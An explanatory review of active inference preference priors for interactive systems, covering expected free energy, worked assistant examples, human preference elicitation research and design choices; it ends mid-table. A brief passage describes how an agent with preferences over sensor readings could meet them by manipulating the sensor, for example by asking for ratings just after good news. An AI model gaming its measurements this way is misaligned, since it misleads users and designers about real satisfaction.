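# Eliciting and calibrating human preference priors for interactive systems

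## What a preference prior is and how it drives behaviour

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that began in neuroscience. It treats an agent, which may be an animal, a person or a computer program, as using a probabilistic model of its surroundings both to work out what is going on and to choose what to do. It represents the agent's goals as a probability distribution, called the preference prior, which gives high probability to observations the agent wants and low probability to those it would rather avoid. Other theories of goal-directed behaviour usually represent goals as a score to maximise.

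For a simple organism, this distribution often follows from the conditions the organism needs to live. Human body temperature works the same way. The body acts to get out of a state such as 35°C, so that state gets a low probability. But a person using a phone, a robot or an AI assistant wants many things they don't need to live. *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) reviewed how designers of interactive systems could use the theory, and predicted "significant research into eliciting and calibrating preference priors". Eliciting means getting people to reveal what they want, through questions, comparisons or ratings. Calibrating means adjusting the strength of the encoded preferences until the model predicts each choice about as often as people make it. Both tasks depend on what the distribution does inside the agent.

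### The agent and its model of the world

An active inference agent has access to the world only through observations, such as sensor readings or a user's keystrokes. Hidden states are the facts that produced those observations, such as where the user's hand is or which of two contacts the user meant. The agent's generative model contains a forward model, which predicts how hidden states will change if the agent takes a given action, and an observation model, which predicts what the agent would observe in each state.

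The agent works in a loop. It starts with a belief, which here means a probability distribution over hidden states. It predicts where its available actions would lead, scores them, and takes one. The forward model then predicts the new state, and the agent uses Bayes' rule to correct that prediction when a new observation arrives. The corrected belief starts the next round. Murray-Smith and colleagues compare this loop to a Kalman filter with an added planning step. A Kalman filter is a standard engineering method for tracking a moving object through noisy measurements.

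The agent uses the preference prior at the planning step. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, write it as *p\**(*o*), a fixed distribution over observations *o* that describes what the agent would like to happen. They keep it separate from the generative model, which describes what will probably happen.

Some papers define preferences over hidden states instead of observations. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025) gives a score for each version and notes that the two are distinct cost functions built around the same criteria. The choice can matter a good deal to a person. Someone who wants the front door locked has a preference over states, while someone who wants the app to display "locked" has a preference over observations, which a faulty sensor could satisfy even with the door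 open.

### Expected free energy

The score that the agent gives each possible action is its expected free energy, *G*. The agent favours actions with a low score. In words:

expected free energy = − information gain − pragmatic value

and in symbols, for an action *a*:

$$G(a) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid a)}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(s\mid o,a)\,\|\,q(s\mid a)\big]\Big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid a)}\big[\ln p^*(o)\big]$$

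Here *q* stands for the agent's predictions, *s* for hidden states, and 𝔼 for an average over the observations the agent predicts. Both terms have a minus sign, so more information and more preferred outcomes each lower the score.

Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty. The agent imagines an observation, works out what it would then believe, and measures how far the new belief is from the old one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>. This is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more, so an observation that would not change the belief contributes nothing. Murray-Smith and colleagues give the example of a dark room, where it is better to turn on the light, even though what appears may be unpredictable, than to risk a worse surprise later from something unseen.

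Pragmatic value is the expected logarithm of the preference prior over the outcomes that an action would bring. An outcome with preference probability 0.9 contributes ln 0.9, or about −0.11, while one with probability 0.1 contributes about −2.30. The highest possible contribution is zero, and the contribution approaches minus infinity as the preference probability approaches zero. Pragmatic value and expected information gain both use natural logarithms, so both are measured in nats and the agent can add them without a separate conversion factor.

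The literature often describes this as minimising expected surprise. Surprise here is a technical term for the negative logarithm of an outcome's probability and does not imply any feeling. When that probability comes from the preference prior, the less the agent wants an outcome, the more surprising it is.

In the usual scheme, the agent converts the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(−*G*) and samples an action from them, so a slightly better action is only slightly more likely to be chosen. Sweeney and colleagues include a precision parameter that makes the agent more or less selective, and a term for habits. They describe the whole rule as a modelling postulate, like decision theory's assumption that agents maximise expected utility. It is an assumption to test against behaviour rather than a proven fact about people.

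de Vries and colleagues show what each ingredient contributes by removing it. Without the information-seeking terms, what remains is a known method of control that steers predicted states towards desired ones. Without the preference term, what remains is Bayesian experimental design, the statistics of choosing the most informative experiment. An agent with no preferences is therefore a pure investigator. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, demonstrated this on a modified version of FrozenLake, a small grid game often used as a test for learning programs. When they took the reward signal out of the game, the active inference agent went on exploring to improve its model. An agent using Q-learning, a common method that learns the value of actions from reward, did not. (A more sophisticated Bayesian learner behaved much like the active inference agent, so the curiosity is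 not unique to the theory.)

### An assistant with a message to send

Suppose a phone assistant has drafted a message for its user. If it sends the message immediately, there is a 0.7 chance that the message is correct, meaning what the user wanted. If it asks first, the chance rises to 0.95, but the question interrupts the user. The preference prior assigns 0.9 to a correct message and 0.1 to a wrong one. Independently, it assigns 0.6 to leaving the user uninterrupted and 0.4 to interrupting. These numbers are illustrative.

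Since the two preferences are independent, their probabilities multiply and their logarithms add. Leaving information gain out, the scores are:

- Send at once: 0.7 × ln 0.9 + 0.3 × ln 0.1 + ln 0.6 ≈ −1.275
- Ask first: 0.95 × ln 0.9 + 0.05 × ln 0.1 + ln 0.4 ≈ −1.131

These are pragmatic values, so the assistant chooses the action with the higher value, which is asking. Writing them as expected free energy flips the signs, to 1.275 for sending and 1.131 for asking. The assistant then chooses the action with the lower value, which is still asking.

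Asking gains about 0.55 nats by making a wrong message less likely and loses about 0.41 through the interruption, so its margin over sending is only 0.14. If the assistant's first guess were right more than about 77% of the time, with everything else unchanged, sending would be better. An assistant that samples actions in proportion to exp(−*G*), instead of always taking the best one, would ask only about 54% of the time. So the strength of the encoded preferences matters as well as their order.

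The calculation also leaves out the value of what the assistant learns from the answer, beyond the better odds of a correct message. The full score would include that information gain.

### Preferences and rewards

A reader who knows reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward, may wonder what a preference prior adds. A designer could just as well give the assistant points for a correct message and deduct points for an interruption.

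Murray-Smith and colleagues distinguish rewards from preferences. For them, a reward belongs to the environment, so theorists assume it stays fixed, while a preference belongs to the agent and can change as the agent's priorities do. In a model of someone pointing at targets on a screen, the preference prior can move to a new target as soon as the person has selected the old one. Sajid and colleagues treat a reward signal as just another observation, which an agent may like more or less. The same outcome can therefore be worth different amounts to different agents, or to one agent at different times. In the message example, an interruption is bad only because of this user's preferences, and it may bother them less on a quiet afternoon.

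This is a real difference in outlook, but the mathematics underneath is thin. Take the logarithm of a preference prior and the result is a utility function. Sweeney and colleagues define utility in just this way, as *u*(*o*) = ln *p\**(*o*), which makes pragmatic value the same thing as expected utility. The conversion also runs backwards. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, start from a reward *R* and build a preference distribution from it:

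$$p^*(o) \propto \exp\big(\beta R(o)\big)$$

The original formula is written over states, but the form is the same. β sets how sharply the distribution favours the most rewarding outcomes. With β at 1, the assistant's probabilities of 0.9 for a correct message and 0.1 for a wrong one correspond to a reward difference of about 2.20, and its 0.6 and 0.4 correspond to about 0.41. Only differences in reward matter, because adding the same constant to every reward does not change the distribution.

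Recent work tends to convert readily between preferences and rewards. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) describes "preference priors" as exponentiated rewards. *Active Inference with People* (2026), which uses the two-term score to choose designs for adaptive experiments on human participants, treats the pragmatic term as expected utility, with the log preference as the reward. Even Sajid and colleagues, who distinguish preferences from rewards, concede that "in one sense, this is a false distinction".

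In what sense is it a true one, then? The conversion holds for the preference term alone, and an agent that minimises the whole of *G* can still behave differently from one that maximises reward. Besides seeking information, it tends to match its preference distribution where a reward maximiser would push for the best outcome every time. A rearrangement of the formula makes this visible:

$$G(a) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(o\mid a)\,\|\,p^*(o)\big] + \text{ambiguity}$$

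The first term, called risk, is the gap between the outcomes the agent predicts and the outcomes it prefers. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. Suppose the assistant can draft a message in two ways, one that is always right and one that is right nine times in ten. Suppose also that it can tell without ambiguity how each message turned out, and that interruptions play no part. A reward maximiser picks the perfect method. The active inference agent picks the worse one, because its nine-to-one record matches the preference prior of 0.9 and 0.1 and so has a risk of exactly zero, while the perfect method has a risk of about 0.105. The perfect method has the higher pragmatic value, but here the information gain from the other method's uncertain outcome outweighs that advantage.

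Few designers who assign 0.9 to a correct message want one message in ten to go wrong. A sharper distribution would better express what they want. Da Costa and colleagues proved that as the distribution sharpens without limit (β → ∞), the action sequences that minimise expected free energy also maximise expected reward, provided the agent knows how its actions change the world and infers hidden states exactly. Even in that limit, the standard way of selecting actions is guaranteed to be optimal only one step ahead. A recursive version, in which the agent assumes it will also choose well later, extends the guarantee to any finite number of steps.

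For finding out what people want, the formal equivalence matters more than the philosophical difference. Economists, psychologists and machine learning researchers have long measured utilities and inferred rewards, and their methods carry over to preference priors through a logarithm. The result still needs care when used in a full active inference agent, where a preference probability of 0.9 can act as a target frequency as well as a measure of desire.

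### Wanting something and being unsure what someone wants

In active inference, a "preference prior" is a set of preferences expressed as a distribution. The term can be misleading because in Bayesian statistics a prior is what someone believes before seeing the data. A statistician unfamiliar with the term could reasonably take it to mean a system's initial guess about what its user prefers. Murray-Smith and colleagues avoid shortening it to "priors", as some authors do, because the overloaded word is confusing.

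An interactive system needs both the user's preferences and a belief about them. The belief is a probability distribution over the preference priors that the user might have. New evidence changes this belief but need not change what the user wants.

A system loses useful information when it merges a user's preference prior with its own uncertainty about that prior. For example, one user of a heating controller may not care whether the room is at 18°C or 22°C, so that user's preference prior is 0.5 for each. A new user may care very much, but the controller has no information about which temperature this person prefers. It therefore assigns equal probability to a preference prior of 0.99 for 18°C and 0.01 for 22°C, and to the reverse. The average of those two distributions is also 0.5 for each temperature. Either setting will suit the indifferent user, but the controller has a strong reason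 to ask the new user before changing the temperature. A system that stores only the average cannot distinguish the two cases.

Keeping the belief separate lets expected free energy inform both the system's questions and its actions. Questions to the user provide information gain about which preference prior is right, and the pragmatic term then guides action under the preferences the system has inferred to be likely. *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (2026) proposes a system of this kind, in which a program between a user and a robotic arm holds probabilistic beliefs about the user's hidden preferences. The program requests feedback chosen to reduce its uncertainty, then moves the arm towards the objective it has inferred, rather than treating the user's input as direct commands. The user in this work is simulated, so the objective has a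 definite form that the program can in principle discover, which may not be true of real people's objectives.

### Modelling the user and building the system

Designers can use a preference prior to model the user as an active inference agent and predict what that person will do with a piece of software, or to build the software itself as an agent that acts on preferences.

User models are mostly used at the design stage, to test an interface on simulated people before real ones try it. *An Active Inference Model of Mouse Point-and-Click Behaviour* (2025) simulates a person moving a cursor to targets of various sizes and clicking on them. The simulated movements are plausible and varied, but the paper reports "a profusion of parameters" and serious difficulties with inference, even for a task that most people would consider among the simplest on a computer. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study*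 (2026) applies the same approach to someone reading a data visualisation. One term of the score draws the viewer towards preferred outcomes, and the other towards observations that resolve the viewer's uncertainty.

A system that acts on preferences interacts with a real person in real time. Murray-Smith and colleagues describe a soft companion robot, roughly a substitute for a cat, whose preference prior is close to zero for states in which its owner is sad, angry or agitated. The robot may keep moving gently when that seems to comfort the owner, or squirm a little to find out whether anyone is there. Nobody has built this robot, and the paper is theoretical, with no implementations or results. The example is meant to make designers think about what preferences such a robot should have.

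The two uses call for different standards of success. A preference prior in a user model is good if the model predicts what people do, including what they do out of haste or habit. In a system that acts for someone, the prior is good if the system's actions leave that person better off. For example, someone who sends messages without rereading them may be easy to model as a person who hardly minds mistakes, but they may still not want an assistant to make more.

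Some systems that act for a person also contain a model of that person. In the semi-autonomous car that Murray-Smith and colleagues describe, the model of the driver has a preference prior for safe and comfortable driving and for reaching a certain destination. The car's own preference prior is to align with the driver's preferences, perhaps along with minor concerns such as reducing mechanical wear. The destination is easy to overlook because drivers wouldn't think to mention that they want to go somewhere, but without it the car might minimise surprise by staying in the garage.

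## Why human preferences are harder to specify than an organism's needs

Someone has to choose the values in a preference prior before an agent can act on it. Murray-Smith and colleagues say this is often fairly easy in biological work, because the preferred observations are the ones that go with states in which the organism thrives. They call defining preferences for human behaviour "less trivial". Their open problems include how to elicit preference priors, how to check that a prior represents what the person wants, and how to combine several people's preferences into one more general distribution.

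Murray-Smith and colleagues state the difference between organisms and people in a single sentence without arguing for it, though their examples of teaching and driving suggest some of the reasons. Another reason, from experimental psychology, is harder to deal with. People sometimes have no settled preference until somebody asks.

### Where an organism's preferences come from

An organism can survive in only a small share of the conditions it might encounter. *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* (Friston and Ao, 2011) describes an organism by the probability of finding it in each possible state over a long period. A fish, for example, is much more likely to be in water than on land. An animal's temperature stays within certain bounds, and the animal usually dies if its temperature crosses them.

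They then define the value of a state as the logarithm of this long-run probability. A state therefore counts as valuable because organisms of that kind spend their time in it, whereas in reinforcement learning an agent goes to certain states because they are valuable. The organism doesn't have to learn this distribution, since the distribution is part of what makes it a fish or a mouse. Natural selection makes the distribution favour survivable states, because innate preferences that led animals out of those states would die out with the animals.

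A modeller can take much of an organism's preference prior from a physiology textbook. Suppose the prior for body temperature is a bell curve centred on 37°C with a standard deviation of 0.5°C (an illustrative figure). The log preference falls with the square of the distance from the centre, so it is half a nat lower at 36.5°C than at 37°C, and eight nats lower at 35°C. The centre is the set point, the value towards which the body regulates itself, and the width reflects how far healthy bodies stray from it. Biologists can measure both without relying on reported preferences.

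Even for organisms, the states they usually occupy are an imperfect guide to what selection favours. The philosopher Colin Klein points out in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018) that existing is different from being well adapted, because evolution also requires organisms to reproduce. An animal that lives safely for years but never breeds has stayed in its usual states without passing on its genes.

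### What people want from software

Most of what people want from software has no physiological set point. A designer can't use physiology to work out how many notifications a day are too many, or how formal an email to a landlord should be. Both the centre and the width of the preference curve have to come from another source, and often the outcomes don't lie on a scale that a curve could cover.

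The person may not be able to supply the answer directly either. Murray-Smith and colleagues quote the architect Christopher Alexander, who thought it almost impossible to describe a house that fits its surroundings, but very easy to name the particular things that stop it from fitting. Similarly, someone may reject a draft email as too stiff without being able to describe the one they want. The complaint lowers the probability of stiff drafts but doesn't specify which other drafts should become more probable.

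Goals also change partway through a task. When someone clicks on targets, the modeller knows when the goal changes because the click marks it. Someone booking a flight may start out wanting the cheapest fare, notice that it involves a night in an airport, and from then on care mostly about the arrival time. The record of clicks doesn't mark that change. The preference may not even have changed, since the traveller may always have wanted to sleep in a bed and only just learned what the cheap fare involved. Theories of interaction offer little help here. Murray-Smith and colleagues cite Hornbæk and Oulasvirta's complaint that most concepts of interaction explain little about how people form intentions or how interaction affects them.

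What people want now can also conflict with what they want eventually. Murray-Smith and colleagues use the example of education, where students often put up with discomfort for a later benefit. A tutoring program that shared a student's preferences midway through a hard exercise would end it. If the program could plan over months, it might calculate that the exercise was worth finishing. But long-range planning takes a great deal of computation, so a practical agent plans only a short way ahead. Its preferences therefore have to be about events within a single lesson, such as the student getting some problems wrong and then correcting them, that stand in for a benefit many lessons later.

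This is why Murray-Smith and colleagues conclude that the system's preference prior need not mirror the user's. It also means the tutor's prior contains a theory of how people learn. If that theory is wrong, the designer can get the prior wrong even while knowing exactly what the student hopes to achieve.

People also care about others. Murray-Smith and colleagues mention a self-driving car that is courteous as well as safe, and a preference for not wasting energy. A model of courtesy has to include the pedestrian's situation as well as the passenger's. Some of these preferences concern things the person will never observe. Someone who gives money to a family abroad wants the family to receive it, not just to get a convincing receipt. As with the locked front door, the designer has to specify preferences over hidden states, and the system has to be able to make a reasonable guess about those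 states. Deciding how much weight to give the family's own wishes is a separate problem.

All of these are difficulties in describing a preference the person already has. With enough patience and good data, a designer might hope to overcome them.

### When the question shapes the answer

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. In their first experiment, 173 students saw pairs of bets with about the same average payoff and chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Later the students saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) put a higher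 price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. The opposite reversal was rare.

Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and then don't adjust far enough for the odds. When people choose between two bets, they give the odds more weight.

No preference prior can by itself reproduce both answers when people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Under any fixed prior, one of the two bets has the higher expected log preference, so people should both choose it and price it higher. A model that fits both answers needs an extra part describing how people respond to each kind of question, and the designer then has to decide which kind of answer, if either, shows what the person wants.

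David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding that people often choose one bet but put a higher price on another. Their *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) confirmed it instead. People who chose the safer bet priced the riskier one higher 56% of the time with imaginary stakes and 70% of the time with real money. Reversals in the other direction happened only 11% and 13% of the time, respectively, and random mistakes would be unlikely to produce that imbalance. But James Cox and Grether reported in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996) that the imbalance disappeared after five rounds of an auction with feedback. Some preferences seem to settle with practice, which a user setting up a new app hasn't had.

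Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, found that an irrelevant number could change how much people would pay. They asked 55 MBA students to write down the last two digits of their social security numbers and treat them as a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy each of six products at that price, then stated the most they would pay. Those whose digits were above the median offered 57% to 107% more than the others, depending on the product. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball.

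So the order of the students' preferences stayed the same while the amounts changed by a factor of three. This is a problem for a preference prior, because the strength of a preference affects what an agent does. In the earlier example of the assistant with a message to send, the prior gave 0.6 to leaving the user uninterrupted, and the assistant asked before sending. Raising that figure to 0.64 would make it send without asking. If an arbitrary number on the settings screen raised a user's answer by that much, it would determine whether the assistant asked.

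Later studies found smaller effects. In *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis (2012) tried the same manipulation and found very weak effects with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List (2014) repeated another of the 2003 experiments, in which people named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. They found a much smaller effect than the original, and it was not statistically significant. Assuming that users' answers can swing threefold would therefore be unwise, but smaller shifts remain plausible, especially for things people have never had to put a value on, such as most settings in new software.

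People can also lose track of what they chose. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26% of the switches, even counting suspicions they mentioned only afterwards. Many who missed a switch explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

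Choice blindness also occurs with tastes and smells. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues ran a similar trick on supermarket shoppers tasting jam and smelling tea, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even with tastes as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, they noticed no more than half. In a later experiment with faces, *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), people who had received the photograph they had rejected became more likely to choose that face when they saw the pair again. A system that misreports a user's earlier choice could likewise shift the user's preference toward the misreported option.

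The most useful follow-up for someone designing an interview is *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (Claire Petitmengin and colleagues, 2013). It repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices a trained interviewer helped participants describe how they had decided. With this help, participants detected 80% of the switches. So people may have better access to their reasons than the original result suggests, if someone helps them examine those reasons.

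These experiments mostly involve choices with little at stake, such as bets that people wouldn't normally make and strangers' faces seen for a few seconds. They don't show that a badly worded question can change a firmly held preference, such as a vegetarian's avoidance of meat. But much of what an interactive system needs to know concerns minor preferences, such as which jam someone likes.

### Animals are less simple than the contrast suggests

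The comparison so far has slightly oversimplified animals, which usually act before a variable leaves its set point. Many drink while eating, before the food can dehydrate them. Klein (2020), in the unpublished letter *Predictive Processing*, quotes a 1970 paper on cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals, in which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby called regulation by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior". An animal that responds to a lion only after something has gone wrong has responded too late. Animals also trade one need against another, as when a bird risks its safety to feed in the open with hawks nearby.

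Even one of Friston and Ao's simulated agents has preferences that change over time. The agent is a car in a valley, and its target is on the hillside to the right. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so it first has to drive up the opposite slope to gain momentum. The target's attractiveness depends on a hidden variable that represents satiety. When satiety is low, only places near the target are attractive, and when it is high, all places are equally attractive. Reaching the target raises satiety, which then fades, so the car keeps leaving and coming back.

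Changing goals and short-term sacrifice are therefore not unique to people, and active inference can represent both. This was easy for Friston and Ao because they needed only one extra variable and had written the rule for how it rose and fell. Hunger in a real animal is messier but still measurable. Nobody has an equivalent measure for what changed when the traveller stopped caring about the fare.

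Friston and Ao also write that most of the interesting biological questions may concern priors that an animal acquires during its life rather than inherits. A dog that has learned to love one particular ball has a preference that no physiology textbook contains. Some systems for people, meanwhile, can rely on set points. An automated insulin pump, for example, can take its preferred range of blood glucose largely from medical guidance. In both animals and people, preferences are harder to specify when they concern something other than bodily needs, as they mostly do when people use software.

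An animal with badly wrong innate preferences tends to die or leave fewer offspring, whether or not anyone has studied it, but a messaging assistant with a wrong preference prior keeps sending messages. The only available check is to ask the person, whose answers may depend on how the question is worded.

### Are desires predictions?

Some critics of predictive processing, a family of theories that includes active inference, make a more basic objection: desires are the wrong sort of thing to represent as predictions. In these theories, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the errors, either by changing its predictions or by acting to make them come true. The strongest versions hold that wanting a drink is a prediction of having one that resists revision.

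The best-known difficulty is the dark room problem. If an agent wants only to avoid unexpected input, it should find a dark, empty room and stay there. Defenders reply that what counts as unexpected depends on the agent's model. A hungry agent that firmly expects a full stomach will keep getting prediction errors in the dark room and go out to eat. *The Problems with Prediction* presents this as the typical explanation of why animals don't avoid all stimulation. It also raises the worry that replacing desires with predictions removes the distinction between what is probable for an agent and what is valuable to it. People pursue some outcomes that they think are unlikely, and the theory has to account for this. Klein was harsher about the proposed solutions in his 2018 paper, calling them either empirically inadequate or computationally intractable.

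*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) sets out in detail an argument that Klein developed in 2020. Suppose an agent drinks because it predicts that it drinks when thirsty. The prediction has to resist evidence, or a long dry spell would teach the agent to expect thirst and stop looking for water. Yet when the agent learns that the tap water is contaminated, the same prediction ought to change at once. The theorist can add an exception for contaminated water and another for the next surprise, but the list has no obvious end. An agent whose desires are separate from its predictions can just stop wanting the tap water and leave its other beliefs alone.

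The AI researcher Steven Byrnes makes the point more bluntly in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023), which criticizes the broad principle from which Friston developed active inference. In a section added in December 2024, he observes that people can want something without expecting it, and vice versa, and that he has yet to see the theory's defenders address this in a way that makes sense to him. He also objects to the theory's vocabulary, in which a thermostat "predicts" a steady temperature and its heater makes the prediction come true. This puts the thermostat in the same category as a supercomputer that forecasts the weather.

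Byrnes also argues that predictions and actions receive different feedback. After a failed prediction, the brain can observe what it should have predicted, but after an action turns out badly, it can't observe which other action would have gone better. He concludes that the brain needs at least partly different algorithms for the two, and that a single equation covering both hides the difference.

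Defenders have replied in two ways. In *Beyond desire?* (2020), the philosopher Andy Clark accepts that desires are a kind of prediction and argues that this does no harm. He describes desires as webs of prior beliefs held over different timescales, some of which concern what the agent would observe if it acted. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (2022), Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer distinguish active inference models of movement from models of decision-making. They argue that the decision models contain terms that correspond to desires, even though the word doesn't appear in the mathematics.

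Junker and colleagues locate those terms in the standard models that use expected free energy. One table holds what the agent expects to observe in each state, a second holds how states change, and a third holds the agent's preferred outcomes. An agent that prefers to see red may explore a world that turns out to be entirely blue. It learns to expect blue, but the third table doesn't change, so it still prefers red. Byrnes thought the theory couldn't accommodate this ordinary situation, in which an agent wants something it doesn't expect.

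This reply works for the kind of preference priors Murray-Smith and colleagues have in mind, where the distribution over preferred outcomes is separate from the generative model. Much of the confusion comes from the word "belief", which in this literature can mean any probability distribution, including one that functions as a desire. Klein's and Byrnes's objections still apply to the stronger claim that desires are only predictions. Junker and colleagues think the theory's supporters must choose between an account of the mind that uses only predictions and one that explains everything people do.

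Preferences also have to stay separate from expectations during learning. Junker and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Noor Sajid and others in which the agent learns its preferences by counting what it observes, much as it learns everything else. When the simulated agent met obstacles more often than its goal, it came to prefer obstacles. Under the same rule, an assistant could conclude that its user prefers error messages because they appear often.

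*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, written in 2023 before Byrnes added his point about wanting and expecting, defends the principle against most of his original post but concedes some of his criticism about where preferences come from. It suggests treating active inference as inspired by the free energy principle rather than derived from it. The agent's preferences then become a starting assumption that the principle doesn't need to explain. On that reading, active inference specifies what form a user's preferences should take, but a designer has to find their content some other way.

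## Setting a preference prior by hand

The most direct way to set a preference prior is to choose the numbers by hand. *Computational Phenotyping in Psychiatry* gives a small worked example in which a simulated person looks for a reward in one of two arms of a maze and can first visit a cue that shows which arm to try. The model has seven possible observations. The modeller assigns a strong preference to finding the reward and a strong aversion to entering an arm and finding nothing.

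Murray-Smith and colleagues write that people commonly find preference priors more intuitive to set than rewards, which is plausible when there are only seven outcomes. Designers working with more outcomes have had little guidance. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) say in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that earlier work gave "hardly any attention" to how designers should specify the distribution, or to how their choice affects what an agent does and learns.

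### Which outcomes to include

An agent can only have preferences about things its model represents, so a designer sometimes has to add an observation just so the agent can have a preference about it. In *An Active Inference Model of Mouse Point-and-Click Behaviour*, for example, Markus Klar and colleagues gave their simulated user a signal whenever it clicked outside the target, like the beep that pointing studies often use, so that the user could prefer not to get it.

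The agent isn't penalized for anything the designer leaves out of the prior. In *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm*, a simulated arm has to touch two of four objects at the same time, with no penalty for touching the other two as well. Touching extra circles in a simulation is harmless, but a real arm could knock over a full glass.

A designer who has no preference about some outcome can express that in two ways, which have different effects. One is to give every value of the outcome the same probability. The other is to set the preferred distribution equal to whatever the agent currently predicts. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) uses the second method, which it describes as "liking whatever we predict will happen", for variables that don't matter to a task. For example, a task might involve an object's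 position, shape and size but depend on only some of them.

The difference is visible when expected free energy is written as risk, the gap between predicted and preferred outcomes, plus ambiguity. When the preference copies the prediction, risk is always zero and only ambiguity is left, so the agent avoids noisy readings of that variable but is otherwise indifferent to it. When the preference is flat, the two terms combine into a constant minus the information gain, so the agent still seeks information. Suppose an assistant's designer has no view about where the user should be. A flat preference over location readings would still give the assistant a reason to find out where the user is, while a preference that copies the prediction would not.

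### Observations or hidden states

The designer also has to decide whether the preferences are about observations, such as the app displaying "locked", or about the hidden states behind them, such as the door being locked. Observations can be easier to start with. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) points out that the designer needs only snapshots of the environment in the right state. But artificial agents have rarely used such preferences, because detailed observations such as camera images are hard to match. Preferences over hidden states avoid this problem, but the designer has to know what the model's states mean, and often nobody knows this when a neural network has learned them.

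Someone might want to specify both, for example that the user should be satisfied and that a satisfaction sensor should say so. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, showed that the two sets of preferences can contradict each other. Statisticians call the agent's observation model, *P*(*o* | *s*), its likelihood. If the preference distribution covers both states and observations and must share that likelihood, then the preferences over states determine the preferences over observations:

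$$p^*(o) = \sum_s P(o\mid s)\,p^*(s)$$

Suppose the sensor reads "satisfied" for 80% of satisfied users and 30% of other users. If *c* is the preferred probability that the user is satisfied, the preferred probability of a "satisfied" reading is 0.8*c* + 0.3(1 − *c*), or 0.3 + 0.5*c*. Since *c* is between 0 and 1, the result must be between 0.3 and 0.8. A designer who chose 0.95 would need *c* to be 1.3, which is not a probability. Champion and colleagues use an example with an even noisier sensor, in which the preferred "probabilities" of the two states come out as 2 and −1.

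The constraint comes from the standard derivation of the state-based version of expected free energy from the observation-based one, which assumes that the preference distribution and the agent's model share a likelihood. An agent that uses only one kind of preference can ignore this, and Champion and colleagues accept that such agents work. The constraint also disappears if each hidden state always produces its own distinct observation, which is rarely true of sensors that measure people.

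The permitted range is useful even to a designer who sets preferences only over observations. Satisfying every user would produce "satisfied" readings 80% of the time, so an agent with a preference of 0.95 can't reach that rate by satisfying people. It can close the gap only if its model includes a way to influence the sensor directly, such as asking for a rating just after delivering good news.

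Choosing between preferences over states and preferences over observations also affects how readily the assistant acts. Suppose the preferred probability of a satisfied user is 0.9, so the matching preference for a "satisfied" reading is 0.75. The user currently has a 50% chance of being satisfied, and the assistant can raise this to 90% by asking a question. Asking lowers the risk by 0.51 nats with preferences over states, but by only 0.09 nats with the matching preferences over observations, because the noisy sensor makes satisfied and dissatisfied users harder to tell apart. Asking also lowers ambiguity by 0.04 nats in both cases. If an interruption costs 0.41 nats, as it did for the assistant with a message to send, the assistant asks only when its preferences are over states.

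Champion and colleagues show that the score based on states is never lower than the matching score based on observations, but they leave open how much this matters for behaviour. They consider state preferences safer because these are always valid, but think observation preferences are often more practical because a designer can write them before the model is complete. With human users, state preferences still require someone to measure how often the sensor is right about satisfied and dissatisfied people, which is difficult.

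### How sharp to be, and whether to set intermediate goals

A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one outcome, while a soft one spreads it over several. Either can stay fixed or change over time. Torresan and colleagues compared the four combinations in a three-by-three grid, where agents started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. The agents could always see which square they were in but had to learn what their moves did. Each agent had 200 attempts, called episodes, of four moves each. Of the 256 possible sequences of four moves, six reach the goal.

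The soft preferences gave more probability to squares closer to the goal. Half of the agents had intermediate goals that marked out a route, with a separate preference distribution for each step. The others had one distribution for the final goal, which applied at every step. There were ten agents of each kind.

| Preferences | How many agents reached the goal |
|---|---|
| Hard, with intermediate goals | All ten in every episode from the 8th onwards |
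| Soft, with intermediate goals | Slower to improve, and fewer than ten in several episodes even after the 17th |
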